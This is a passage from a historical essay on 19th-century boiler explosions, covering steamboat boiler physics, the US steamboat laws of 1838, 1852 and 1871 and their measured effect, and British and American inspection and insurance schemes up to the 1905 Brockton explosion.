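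Many boilers on western boats had little strength to spare even when new. Bernhardt describes plates as thin as 3/16 of an inch, and boilers whose sides visibly moved in and out as the engine's valves opened and closed. In the early 1850s, river engineers commonly ran boilers at 175 to 200 psi. At 200 psi, a new 42-inch boiler of 3/16-inch plate would be at four-fifths of its bursting pressure.

Overheating weakens a boiler much as losing metal does. At 110 psi, the seam of the quarter-inch boiler carries a third of the stress that would break it, so it fails at that pressure if heat reduces its strength by two-thirds. The formula doesn't apply to the flues, the tubes that carry hot gas through the water. Steam presses on them from outside, and they can buckle well before the stress is high enough to break the iron, especially if they are long or not quite round. Such collapses were common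 on steamboats and often killed people near the boilers.

The formula is an example of failure physics, a known quantitative relation between measurable conditions and the point at which a thing fails. It lets an engineer choose a valve setting before anyone lights the fire, and lets an inspector lower the setting years later if the metal has thinned. Federal law later required one kind of check, the hydrostatic test, for steamboats. Designing a similar valve for an AI system would require a comparable relation for AI.

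### Low water and the doctor pump

In a steamboat boiler the water typically stood only an inch above the flues. If it fell by more than that, it exposed the tops of the flues, which began to overheat. Bernhardt gives a margin of six or seven inches for low-pressure boilers and about fourteen for locomotives.

This was most likely to happen at a landing. Crews kept the fire burning to have steam for departure, so the water continued to boil away, but the pump that refilled the boilers ran off the main engine, which had stopped. The safety valve did not help, and if it blew off steam, the water level fell even faster. Langlois and colleagues report that explosions occurred overwhelmingly at or near docks. To keep the pump working, some crews left the paddle wheels turning slowly at the wharf, or steamed in a circle while small boats ferried the passengers.

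Passengers crowding to one side could also tilt a boat enough to uncover its flues. Steamboat men called this tilting careening. Large boats had up to seven boilers side by side, with pipes that let water run from the higher ones to the lower ones. Across seven 42-inch boilers, a tilt of half a degree lowers the water in the highest boiler by more than an inch. When the boat came level again, water flowed back over the hot metal.

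The "doctor" pump dealt with the shortage of water at landings. It had its own small steam engine, so the crew could feed the boilers while the main engine was stopped. According to Langlois and colleagues, it got its name because it cured the boilers' ills, and it came into wide use in the years just before 1852. It was an active safeguard, since it needed steam, working machinery and an engineer who knew when the boilers were short of water.

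The water level in a boiler was hard to judge. Engineers opened small taps at different heights to see whether water or steam came out. Foam could rise to a tap well above the true water level and make a nearly dry boiler seem full. The Franklin Institute's committee criticised these taps, but glass tubes that showed the level directly became practical only around 1850, when makers developed a glass that steam did not quickly cloud.

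In Britain, the engineers William Fairbairn and John Hetherington patented a boiler in 1844 that, according to Electric Scotland, had two small fire tubes in place of one large one. The smaller tubes withstood the surrounding pressure better. They also left room for much deeper water above them, so a fireman who forgot the feedwater had longer to notice before the metal overheated.

### How the findings spread

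The Franklin Institute published its first report on the experiments in 1836, and Johnson's findings on materials followed in 1837. Langlois and colleagues say that the original report had a print run of only 500, although it also appeared in instalments in the Institute's journal. Few people who worked on the rivers knew about it. In December 1848 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, sent the Senate a new report on boiler explosions, with long extracts from the Institute's study. Burke's report had a print run of 10,000 in 1849, and Langlois and colleagues suggest that 1849 may have been a turning point in public understanding.

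In the meantime the old theories survived. After the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in 1838, newspapers and gossips blamed low water, red-hot boilers and hydrogen. In *Explosion of the Steamer Redstone*, an 1852 letter to the Institute's journal, Thomas Bakewell recalled examining pieces of two of the *Moselle*'s boilers that were still joined together. The lead sealing the joint between them had not melted. From this and other intact lead joints, Bakewell concluded that the water had stood at least three inches above the middle of the boilers, high enough to cover or nearly cover the flues.

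The *Redstone* exploded in April 1852. Its boilers usually ran at 140 psi and sometimes at as much as 170. Its engine had stuck while the crew were trying to leave a landing, and steam was building up in the boilers. The captain still thought the water must have been low. Bakewell, who blamed the steam pressure, called this a sample of the "prevailing idea, that boilers cannot burst with plenty of water".

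The explosion of the *Glencoe* at St. Louis that spring was harder for Bakewell to explain. John Ryan, an assistant engineer, said on his deathbed that he had repeatedly warned the first engineer that the water was low, and that the boilers exploded the instant cold water reached them. His brothers passed his statement on to a newspaper. Ryan's account sounds like the flash theory, but the hot metal could already have been so weak that a modest rise in pressure broke it, and he could not have told the difference. Britain had the same problem. According to Electric Scotland, fanciful theories lasted there because explosions destroyed the evidence and owners were unwilling to admit fault.

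Printing more copies of works on explosions would not have been enough. The *Knoxville* exploded at New Orleans in December 1850. T. J. Haldeman, the captain of a nearby steamboat, reported that a boy had offered its engineer a pamphlet by Evans about explosions that day, and that the engineer replied that he understood his business and had no use for such books. Haldeman was an enthusiast for Evans's safety guard. He had complained twenty years earlier that scarcely one engineer in twenty could do the calculation for a safety valve.

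Apprenticeships on the rivers could be as short as three months, and boat owners often chose cheap engineers over skilled ones. An engineer who could not calculate a valve setting would have had little use for Johnson's measurements of iron. Owners who understood the measurements still had to pay for thicker plates and better iron. Bernhardt found that boat owners and manufacturers were short of cash and skimped on safety.

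Some skilled engineers also distrusted the scientists. Charles Hinman, a practical engineer, disputed three learned investigators' account of an 1838 explosion and wrote of keeping to "the shore of practical knowledge". He thought foaming had misled the man in charge about how much water the boilers held. The taps used to check the water level did have this weakness.

Boilers on the western rivers were becoming safer before the Institute published its report. Yearly estimates from Langlois and colleagues average about 4.4 explosions per 100 million person-miles for 1825 to 1829, and about 2.0 for 1832 to 1836. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research and its distribution may have improved safety more than federal regulation did, but most of the early fall in the explosion rate came too soon for the Institute's findings to explain it. They also credit boilermakers, shipbuilders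 and crews, who over years made small improvements in how boilers were built and run while the theory was still in dispute.

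## The steamboat laws of 1838, 1852 and 1871 and their measured effect

Congress passed three main laws on steamboat boilers, in 1838, 1852 and 1871. Langlois and colleagues call the 1838 law the first federal safety regulation. Explosions became much rarer after 1852, but they had already been getting rarer for decades, so it takes some work to estimate how much of the improvement the 1852 law caused.

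The texts are U.S. Congress' *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* (1838), an amending act that the U.S. Congress passed in 1852, and U.S. Congress' *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life* (1871). Their main provisions on boilers were:

| | 1838 | 1852 | 1871 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats covered | All commercial steam vessels | Passenger steamers, except ferries, tugs and small canal boats | Nearly all steamers on public waterways |
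| Boiler inspection | An opinion every six months | A hydrostatic test every year at 1.5 times the working pressure | The same |
| Working pressure | No limit | 110 psi for a new 42-inch boiler of quarter-inch iron, with others rated by their strength | Stress of no more than a sixth of the plate's tensile strength |
| Loading the safety valve | No rule | $200 and up to 18 months in prison | $200 and up to five years in prison |
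| Low water | No rule | Water four inches above the flues, plus fusible alloys | The same depth, plus a low-water alarm and a tin plug |
| Engineers | Owners must hire skilful ones | Yearly licence after an examination | The same, with licences for captains and chief mates too |
| Central authority | None | Nine supervising inspectors | A national board whose approved rules have the force of law |

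### The law of 1838

Earlier bills had failed. One, introduced after the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour in 1824 and killed 13 people, proposed an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers. Another, in 1832, would have paid for inspections with federal money. The Senate passed a new bill early in 1838, and the House acted after the *Moselle* explosion killed 151 people that April.

Under the new law, a boat owner who needed a certificate applied to the local federal judge, who appointed an inspector. The owner paid the inspector five dollars. The inspector had to state how old the boilers were and whether he thought them "sound and fit for use", but the law did not say what made a boiler sound. According to Langlois and colleagues, the fees were the inspectors' only income from the work, and inspections were often perfunctory and sometimes fraudulent. They consider even a thorough visual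 inspection nearly useless without a hydrostatic test.

The act also required crews to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, which reduced the danger of pressure building up at the landing. On boats without a doctor pump, though, blowing off steam could leave the boilers dangerously short of water.

The law relied mostly on punishment. Anyone on board whose negligence caused a death could get ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. If a passenger sued, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But few people sued, partly because many owners could not afford to pay damages.

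### The law of 1852

The 1852 act changed who paid the inspectors. Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year, depending on the size of the boat, but the money went to the customs collector. Inspectors drew Treasury salaries, from $200 a year in Vermont to $2,000 in New York and New Orleans, so they no longer risked losing a customer when they failed a boat. The owners' fees contradict the statement by Langlois and colleagues that the government took over the cost, as western owners had wanted.

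The act also gave inspectors a standard to apply. The limit of 110 psi let a new boiler of the standard size run at about a third of its bursting pressure. The yearly test at 165 psi ensured a much smaller margin, since a boiler that had lost half its thickness would burst at about 167 psi and could just pass. The British committee of 1817 had wanted valves set at no more than a third of the test pressure, but the American act allowed two-thirds. Even so, the test could find thin plates and bad seams.

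The 1852 act let inspectors put one safety valve out of the crew's reach if they thought this necessary, and the 1871 act kept the same wording. Langlois and colleagues overstate this provision when they list a locked valve among the 1852 act's requirements. The rule on low water was firmer. The pumps had to keep the flues covered "whether such vessel is in motion or not", which called for something like the doctor pump.

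Enforcement of the pressure limit was loose. Bernhardt reports that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold river engineers to 170 psi. The thesis gives the legal limit as 150 psi, but the statute set it at 110 psi. In 1854 the supervising inspector at St. Louis asked for more fusible alloy marked for 150 and 160 psi, which suggests that boats there were openly running well above 110 psi.

### The Evans guard

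The act required fusible alloys on high-pressure boilers, fitted "in a suitable manner" so that steam would escape when they melted. Officials at the Treasury Department, which ran the inspection service, decided that only the Evans Patent Safety Guard met this requirement.

Its inventor, Cadwallader Evans, used Bache's method of shielding the alloy from steam pressure in a metal tube, which touched the flue. When the alloy softened, a spindle set in it could turn, which released steam and warned the engineer. T. J. Haldeman, the captain who had praised the guard after the *Knoxville* explosion, saw one go off at 150 psi with plenty of water in the boiler, and another at no more than 50 psi when the water had sunk below the flues.

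William Gouge, a senior Treasury official, saw the guard as protection against careless engineers. In April 1854 the supervising inspectors resolved that alloys must be shielded from steam pressure. The resolution did not name Evans, but his patented device was the obvious way to comply. About 135 boats had guards when the act passed, and Bernhardt estimates that 300 to 400 had them by 1856, roughly half the boats on the western rivers.

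The guard depended on an alloy that melted at a known temperature. Evans had a recipe but kept it secret, and he died in 1854. The Washington Navy Yard tried to make its own alloys, but their melting points varied by the equivalent of up to 40 psi. The Treasury then turned to James Booth, a chemist at the U.S. Mint in Philadelphia. Booth found that seven parts of tin to four of lead melted fairly sharply. Alloys for higher pressures needed more lead and went through a long mushy stage between solid and liquid. For two of these, the uncertainty was 65°F, or about 100 psi, which Booth said would make an alloy "absolutely valueless".

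Booth's table of melting points stopped at 110 psi, but he later made alloys for higher pressures. Tests aboard the steamboat *Reindeer* in 1856 showed that the alloys for 140 and 150 psi melted at temperatures at least 10 to 15 degrees too high. At 150 psi, an error of that size means the pressure would be 20 to 30 psi too high before the guard went off.

Many engineers had disliked the guard from the start. In 1854 the St. Louis engineers' association, speaking for 280 members, argued that alloys made to the same recipe melted at different temperatures, and that an alloy could change each time it melted. The association said a device that worked without the engineer might make sense if engineers were as reckless as people had once thought, but the new law had dealt with that by requiring them to pass examinations and hold licences. It also wanted other inventors to be free to design guards.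 Bernhardt adds that engineers feared for their wages and their control over the machinery.

James McCord, a boiler inspector at St. Louis, collected evidence from about 80 boats on which the alloys had melted 10 to 30 psi away from the expected pressure. Gouge replied that McCord had misinterpreted the evidence, because the alloy responded to heat and should melt at a lower pressure when the water was low. Gouge was right about how the guard was supposed to work, but faulty alloy would also produce scattered readings, and the *Reindeer* tests showed that some of the alloy was faulty.

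Some engineers fastened the guards down. The New Orleans inspector James Curry revoked twelve licences in about a year, mostly for this or for loading safety valves. In February 1859 the *Princess* exploded in Louisiana with an Evans guard on every boiler, killing scores of people. Haldeman suspected that someone had tied the guards down, but the wreckage was too badly damaged to tell. A grand jury blamed low water. It also found that the chief engineer had not reported recent patches to a boiler, so nobody had retested it.

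Later that year an engineer swore that Charles Ross, the supervising inspector at St. Louis, had told him to fill a troublesome guard with lead. Ross denied it, but he called the guards useless and expected his colleagues to abolish them. Treasury Secretary Howell Cobb reminded the supervising inspectors that they had no power to repeal an act of Congress. The guards nevertheless fell out of use in the early 1860s.

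The Evans guard was a passive safeguard, but being passive did not help when its makers could not set its threshold accurately or when engineers tied it down.

### The Sultana and the law of 1871

In April 1865 the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana*, designed for 376 passengers, took on about 2,000 Union soldiers returning from prison camps. Its boiler, which was in poor repair, exploded, and about 1,500 people died. The 1852 act already forbade a boat to carry more passengers than its certificate allowed. The penalty was the fare plus ten dollars for each extra passenger, and collecting it required a lawsuit. Congress passed another law in 1866, *An Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives*, and rewrote the whole system of rules in 1871.

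The 1871 act replaced the disputed alloys with a plug of Banca tin, a pure grade of the metal. Pure tin avoids Booth's problem because it melts at a single temperature. But it cannot do everything Evans had wanted, because a moderate excess of pressure does not melt the plug. Steam in contact with water reaches tin's melting point only at about 400 psi.

The act also based the working pressure on the measured strength of the metal. Makers had to stamp each plate with its tensile strength, the pull per square inch it could bear, and the act limited the stress to one-sixth of that figure. For a 42-inch boiler of quarter-inch iron with a strength of 50,000 psi, this meant a stress of 8,333 psi and a working pressure of about 99 psi. Stronger seams, with two rows of rivets in drilled holes, raised the allowed pressure by a fifth, to about 119 psi.

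Inspectors also had to fit each boat with a sealed steam register, which recorded every time the pressure exceeded the limit and how high it went. The register made cheating easier to prove, though it could not relieve the pressure. The act barred anyone with a financial interest in patented safety equipment from becoming an inspector. It also barred members of engineers' and owners' associations, which had been among the guard's strongest opponents.

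### The fall in explosions

A count of explosions is a poor measure of safety unless it is compared with the amount of travel. David Denault, who co-wrote the 1994 paper, had corrected the old counts from shipping directories and combined them with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers. A person-mile is one person carried one mile. The table below groups the yearly figures from Langlois and colleagues by the law in force.

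| Years | Person-miles | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 3.6 billion | 95 | 994 | 2.6 | 28 |
| 1839–1852 | 16.9 billion | 151 | 1,557 | 0.90 | 9.2 |
| 1853–1860 | 20.8 billion | 47 | 578 | 0.23 | 2.8 |

The paper reports rates, and the counts are those rates multiplied by the mileage. The mileage printed for 1830 repeats the 1828 figure, but the 1830 rates are consistent with 15 explosions and 171 deaths over about 149 million person-miles.

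The explosion rate fell by about three-quarters between the last two periods. Some of that fall would probably have happened without the law, because the rate had been dropping since the 1820s. To separate the two, Langlois and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed:

**log(explosion rate) = constant + a × year + b × log(age of boats) + c × log(people per boat) + d × law**

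The "law" term is 1 from 1853 to 1860 and 0 before that. Its coefficient, d, was -1.049. Because the equation uses logarithms, this multiplies the explosion rate by e^-1.049, or 0.35, so the rate was about 65% lower than expected from the other factors. For deaths the coefficient was -1.755, which means about 83% fewer. These estimates are rough, since the paper's statistics imply 95% confidence intervals of about 34% to 81% for the reduction in explosions and 42% to 95% for the reduction in deaths.

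The paper also projects the pattern from before the law onto the years after it. At the actual mileage, the projected rates give about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that happened. The actual rate was 77% below the projection in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860. If the projection is right, much of the law's effect was to bring forward an improvement that would have come anyway.

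A similar term for the 1838 law was never statistically significant, and the paper does not print its coefficient. This does not prove that the law had no effect. By the paper's figures, 61 boilers exploded in the seven years up to 1838 and another 61 in the next seven, over about twice as many person-miles, so the rate of explosions per person-mile about halved. The existing trend can account for that fall, but without the coefficient we cannot tell how large an effect could have gone undetected.

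The result for 1852 has weaknesses too. The effect was not significant when the "law" term started in 1848 or 1850, which supports the paper's interpretation. When the term started in 1854 or 1856, the effect was smaller but still significant. This is not surprising, because those later periods overlap heavily with the original one, but it means the data cannot date the change precisely.

The paper also reports a Chow test, which checks whether separate equations for the years before and after a change fit significantly better than one equation for the whole period. It gives a test statistic of 5.31, but the sums printed beside that figure give about 3.9. Both values exceed the threshold of 2.71. The later equation rests on only nine years of data, and it counts 1852 as a year under the law, although the new inspections on the western rivers began in January 1853.

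Even if the change did come with the law, the regression cannot show which provision worked. Langlois and colleagues favour the hydrostatic test, but licences, pressure limits and the rule on water supply were introduced with it, and doctor pumps and glass water gauges had spread shortly before. The Evans guard is a less likely explanation for the initial drop, because explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853, before the Treasury began to push the guards. Bernhardt also notes that Denault, in a dissertation a year before the joint paper, had concluded that nobody could show that the inspection service reduced deaths and injuries, and had given more credit to research on stronger boilers.

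The series stops in 1860, so it cannot measure the effect of the 1871 law. It also leaves out the *Sultana*, which killed more than twice as many people as all the explosions from 1853 to 1860 combined.

### Burke's account

The historian John Burke gave the best-known account of these laws in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). As Langlois and colleagues summarise it, Burke argued that steamboat owners left to themselves had failed to protect the public, and that rising deaths and pressure from scientists and engineers slowly overcame the belief that owners' self-interest was protection enough. Langlois and colleagues object that Burke never checked whether the unregulated system was failing, and their figures show that each mile of travel was becoming safer long before any effective law.

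Deaths rose from an average of about 71 a year between 1825 and 1838 to 111 a year between 1839 and 1852, even though the death rate per person-mile fell by two-thirds. Travel had grown faster than safety improved, so journalists and members of Congress saw more disasters although each passenger ran less risk on a given journey.

The risk from steamboat boiler explosions was also less unusual than the disasters made it seem. From 1839 to 1852, these explosions killed about 0.09 people per million person-miles. American cars killed 0.18 people per million vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s. The comparison is loose because a car often carries more than one person, and the steamboat figure leaves out fires, collisions and sinkings.

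The cause of the early improvement is less clear. Langlois and colleagues suggest that, besides better machinery and practice, ownership mattered. An owner with a large stake in a boat had more to lose from an explosion, and so more reason to train and supervise the crew. But the share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24% in 1830 to 32% in 1840 before falling to 14% by 1860, so more concentrated ownership cannot explain the gains of the 1830s.

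Bernhardt instead criticises Burke for relying on statutes and official reports. Laws record what legislators wanted, and the supervising inspectors had reason to write that their system was working. The tied-down guards and the boilers running at 170 psi support that criticism. They also make the drop after 1852 more striking, because engineers and inspectors only partly obeyed the law. Owners had been making boilers safer for decades without an effective law, but the size of the drop suggests that they had not taken some fairly cheap precautions, such as a yearly hydrostatic test.

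## Inspection societies, insurers and the boiler code, 1854 to the 1920s

The steamboat laws did not cover boilers on land, which were far more numerous. In Britain, Parliament passed safety laws for railways in 1840 and for passenger steamships in 1851, but none specifically for factory boilers until 1882. One factory inspector knew of a twelve-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Bartrip gives 104 recorded explosions and 209 deaths for the 1840s, and more than twice as many of each for the 1850s.

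The coroner's inquest was the only official inquiry, and it covered only explosions that killed someone. The engineer William Fairbairn complained that jurors knew little about boilers and almost always returned a verdict of accidental death, which owners could read as permission to carry on. Marten notes that as late as 1866 a Leicester jury blamed an explosion on steam that had split into gases, although a manhole had apparently weakened the shell. In 1869 an Oxford jury asked for a scientific investigation, but the coroner replied that he had no authority to pay for one.

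### The Manchester association

At an inquest in 1851, Fairbairn proposed that local authorities or the government should keep a register of boilers. By 1853 he had given up on the government, and he spent 1854 persuading Manchester manufacturers to hire their own inspectors. The resulting organization, later called the Manchester Steam Users' Association, formally began in January 1855 with 271 of the 635 invited firms as members.

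A firm within 35 miles of the city paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. In return, an inspector examined its boilers regularly and wrote a report, with one copy for the owner and one for the association's files. The inspectors only gave advice, and under the rules the owner remained responsible. Fairbairn hoped the scheme would remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

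The association lost nothing if a boiler it had inspected blew up. Some owners wanted more for their money, and in 1859 the Steam Boiler Assurance Company opened in Manchester to sell insurance together with inspection. The association objected that insurance would make owners careless, and that carelessness deserved punishment rather than reward.

This was a reasonable worry, because an insured owner loses less in an explosion and so has less reason to pay for repairs. But an insurer that must pay for explosions has more reason to look for defects, especially when the sum insured is large. Many British owners insured their boilers for perhaps £100 just to get a cheap inspection, and because the insurer had so little to lose, it sometimes did not inspect them.

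Insurers took so much business from the association that in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it had inspected, which was effectively insurance. Neither kind of scheme settled who should compensate injured workers and neighbours. For much of the century, insurance against liability to the public was considered contrary to public policy.

### What the British Acts added

In 1870 Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company estimated that independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers. Britain had between 100,000 and 200,000, so they covered at most a fifth, and perhaps nearer a tenth. The company's chairman, Charles Thompson, told a parliamentary committee that it could not condemn a boiler, only refuse to renew the policy. He knew of boilers that had stayed in use after his company stopped insuring them, sometimes with disastrous results. Owners also disliked stopping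 production for an internal examination. If they refused, the company had to cancel the policy or inspect only the outside.

The committee nevertheless rejected compulsory inspection in 1871. It thought inspection could not prevent enough explosions to justify compulsion, and that owners would feel less responsible if someone else had approved their boilers. Bartrip doubts the committee was impartial. Nine of its members represented Lancashire, where the inspection companies were based, and its chairman helped run the Manchester association. The trade unions wanted the men in charge of boilers to be examined and certified, as American law already required for steamboat engineers. They said employers opposed this because qualified men would cost more.

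Parliament finally passed the Boiler Explosions Act in 1882, after an explosion at Batley in Yorkshire killed sixteen people. The Act required every explosion to be reported to the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, which could hold an inquiry even if nobody had died. An Act of 1890 extended this to boilers the first had left out, including those in mines, homes and government service. Neither Act required owners to have their boilers inspected or their stokers examined.

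The Acts' main contribution was public information. Marten had complained that the private associations left place names out of their published records, so nobody could identify individual explosions. From 1884 the Board of Trade published annual reports on its inquiries, although Bartrip finds that the reports offered few general lessons.

British deaths fell by about half, but most of the fall came before the first Act could have had any effect. They averaged 71 a year in the 1860s, 62 from 1876 to 1880 and 33 from 1881 to 1885. In 1881, the year before the Act, the figure was already down to 40. (Bartrip's table has the same number for explosions and deaths in every year from 1871 to 1875, which looks like a copying error, so these averages omit the early 1870s.)

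Private inspection is unlikely to explain the whole fall either. If inspectors saw a fifth of all boilers, and those boilers were as dangerous as the rest, preventing every explosion among them would have reduced the total by only a fifth. The inspected share may have grown after 1870, but boilers were also changing. Makers began replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel in 1865, and in the 1870s they adopted drilled rivet holes and machine riveting. Bartrip also points to better medical care, better-educated workers and an 1880 law that made employers liable for some injuries.

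The number of steam engines is uncertain too. Bottomley argues in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* that steam power was more widespread than historians had thought. If so, the risk from each engine before 1870 was lower than older estimates imply.

### How Hartford inspected boilers

The American version began with a discussion club that young engineers and manufacturers formed in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1857. According to the insurance group Munich Re, they concluded that a boiler explodes when the pressure exceeds what the boiler can withstand, so better materials and design, with regular checks for weakness, should prevent explosions. The Franklin Institute's experiments had suggested the same twenty years earlier. The club inspired the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which Munich Re now owns. The company opened in 1866 and had no competitors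 in the American market for seventeen years.

Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reproduces the company's report for February 1869. That month the company's inspectors made 180 visits and examined 332 boilers, 84 of them internally. They also tested 18 with water pressure. They recorded 226 defects and considered 26 of them dangerous. Four boilers were beyond repair, and their owners were replacing them. In one boiler, corrosion had thinned the plates so much that an inspector's hammer went through them.

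Inspectors found 22 overloaded safety valves that month, and three of these no longer worked. One had rusted to its seat. On another, the lever's hinge had corroded solid and broke when the inspector raised the lever. The company pointed out that it found badly corroded boilers even where yearly inspections were compulsory, because state and city laws required only a hydrostatic test, which took no account of scale or internal corrosion.

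The inspectors also gave owners a check on their own staff. Scientific American's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* quotes an inspector who found sediment eight inches deep and more than four feet long at the back of a boiler, set so hard that he needed a hammer and chisel to remove it. The plant's engineer said he had cleaned the boilers three days earlier, and objected to a second examination.

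By November 1889, Hartford Steam Boiler's inspectors were visiting 9,204 boilers in a month, according to the company's magazine, *The Locomotive*. They declared 36 of them unsafe for further use. In a surviving report to a boiler owner (Hartford Steam Boiler, 1907), inspector T. P. Ware found no scale, corrosion or pitting inside the boiler and no sign of distress at the seams. The bracing was sound, and the openings to the outside fittings were clear.

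Fitch's insurance paper *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, from about 1916, reprints the company's list of every defect its inspectors found in 1915. The table below groups the defects.

| Defects found in 1915 | All | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Sediment and scale | 69,481 | 3,520 |
| Corrosion and grooving | 31,433 | 2,101 |
| Defective or leaking tubes | 25,826 | 8,158 |
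| Plates, seams, rivets, braces and stays | 18,507 | 2,395 |
| Water and pressure gauges | 12,201 | 1,823 |
| Safety valves | 3,150 | 856 |
| Everything else | 18,394 | 3,224 |
| Total | 178,992 | 22,077 |

Safety valves accounted for less than 2% of all defects and about 4% of the dangerous ones. Most of the inspectors' work concerned problems that a valve cannot correct, such as scale, corrosion and bad tubes. But the inspectors called more than a quarter of valve defects dangerous, compared with an eighth of defects in general.

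Overloaded valves made up about a tenth of the defects in February 1869 and less than 1% in 1915. Tampering probably became rarer among insured boilers. However, one month from the company's early years is a small sample, and inspectors may have recorded more of the minor faults by 1915.

### Premiums, refusals and claims

Hartford at first charged between 1% and 1.5% of the sum insured each year, with a minimum of $30. In Fitch's example, a plant insured its two boilers for $750 each and its machinery and buildings for $2,500. At 80 psi the owner paid 1% of the $4,000 total, or $40. The rate rose in steps with pressure, to a maximum of 1.5%, or $60.

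An extra $20 a year was a small price for more power, so the premium alone can't have done much to keep pressures down. The threat of being refused insurance was stronger. In 1869 the company stated that it insured no boiler until the owner had put it in good repair. An owner who wanted a policy therefore had to pay for the repairs first, and then expect the inspector to return. The threat didn't work on owners who were content to go uninsured.

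From the early 1880s pressure no longer mattered much to the price, and by the time Fitch wrote, the rates rested mainly on the cost of inspection and the amount at risk. Fitch's preferred formula is:

**premium = 25 × boilers + district charge + 2 × thousands insured + 0.10 × boilers × thousands insured**

The first two terms cover inspection, commission and administration, and the last two cover losses. For two boilers and $20,000 of insurance, the first two terms come to $50 plus the district charge, and the last two come to $44.

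Inspection took about half of all premium income. According to Fitch, this was because careful inspection reduced claims, and any large saving on it risked a bigger increase in losses. In the early example, if half of the $40 premium went on inspection, the remaining $20 would cover one total loss of $4,000 in 200 years, before office costs. A company could stay in business at that price only if its customers' boilers very rarely exploded.

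Owners also wanted inspection more than compensation. A payment of $4,000 would not make up for lost production or replace a dead engineer, and for decades policies did not cover deaths and injuries. By 1916 a single policy could cover property, injuries and deaths for several hundred thousand dollars, which gave the insurer much more reason to inspect well.

Fitch thought that very large explosions were impossible to predict and that good inspection was again the best protection against them. In 1894 thirty-six boilers exploded at once at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, but the damage was all in one place. Boiler insurers faced little risk of correlated loss, in which a single cause damages many insured parties at once, because an explosion in one town did not set off boilers in the next. Premiums from thousands of separate plants could pay for a disaster at one of them.

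### Counting American explosions

No government office counted explosions on land in the United States, so the usual figures come from Hartford, which collected reports on both insured and uninsured boilers. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reprints the total for 1880, when 170 explosions killed 259 people and injured 555. Woodworking mills had 47 of the explosions, far more than any other group.

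The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) puts the number for the same year at 159. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* also says that more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the society's first decade, the 1880s. That is about 200 a year, but Hartford's numbered list for 1889 had reached only 161 by the end of November. Part of the difference could come from how Hartford counted, since the last entry on that list covers three boilers that burst together at a Pennsylvania coal works.

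ASME estimates that the United States had about 100,000 boilers by 1890. Based on Hartford's list, that is roughly 1.8 explosions a year per thousand boilers. In Britain, a member of Parliament spoke in 1882 of one explosion a week. With 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, that is 0.3 to 0.5 a year per thousand. The American rate was probably several times higher, although the British figure combines counts from different years and neither country had a proper census.

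A frequently quoted comparison for 1905 shows an even wider gap, with 14 deaths in Britain and 383 in the United States. The figures are not adjusted for the number of boilers, and a single American disaster that year accounts for 58 of the deaths. Fitch agreed that American casualties were higher and blamed the national spirit of "hustle", along with rapid industrial growth.

The sharpest contrast was between urban and country districts in the United States. Meier (1903), in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*, reports 157 explosions in cities and towns from 1886 to 1896, against 1,985 in country districts. Meier, who was campaigning for uniform boiler rules, adds that the cities had far more steam power, so the explosion rates differed even more than the counts.

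Meier's figures compare boilers in the city and the country, not insured and uninsured boilers. City factories also had larger boilers and more skilled engineers, while saw mills and farms often ran portable engines with little supervision. Meier does not define "country" either, so it is unclear how he would have classified a steelworks ten miles from Pittsburgh, which appears in Hartford's list for November 1889 along with three saw mills and two farm engines.

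Inspection was also most expensive where most of the explosions happened. An inspector could examine several boilers in one visit to a city factory, but might travel for a day to see a single boiler at a saw mill. Fitch reports that this made inspection cost more per boiler in the South and West. A minimum premium of $30 would have been a heavy expense for the owner of a small farm engine.

Neither Bartrip nor Fitch gives separate explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers. Such rates would be hard to interpret, because careful owners were more likely to buy insurance and insurers turned bad boilers away. Suppose an insurer examines 1,000 boilers, finds ten that will burst within a year and refuses to cover them. If the owners keep using them, all ten explode uninsured. The insurer then has no explosions among the boilers it covers, even though its inspections prevented none. Thompson's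 account shows that some boilers in Britain did explode after losing their cover.

Hartford's records of repairs and replacements are better evidence that inspection prevented explosions. A boiler that a hammer could pierce would probably have failed before long, and the owners of the four boilers condemned in February 1869 were replacing them. But nobody can say how many of the 22,077 dangerous defects recorded in 1915 would have led to an explosion.

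### Brockton, 1905

On the morning of 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It wrecked the boiler house and brought down the part of the building where about 200 people were working. The explosion started a fire within minutes. It also disabled the factory's automatic sprinklers, because the collapse broke their pipes. Fifty-eight people died, many of them trapped in the wreckage.

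The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) gives the account of Hartford, which had insured and inspected the boiler since it was new. The boiler was six feet across and made of 3/8-inch plate. Its maker had tested it at 150 psi in 1891. An inspector examined the inside on 28 December 1904 and found no defects. As far as the records show, the boiler then stood idle until the day before the explosion. Investigators found its fusible plug unmelted, which is good evidence that the water had not run low.

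The cause was apparently a crack in a lap joint, a seam where two overlapping plates are riveted together. The overlap keeps the shell from being a true circle. Each time the pressure rises, it pushes the shell toward a rounder shape and bends the plate slightly at the seam. After years of this, a crack can start on the face where the two plates touch. It can't be seen from inside or outside the boiler until it breaks through the plate or reaches a rivet hole.

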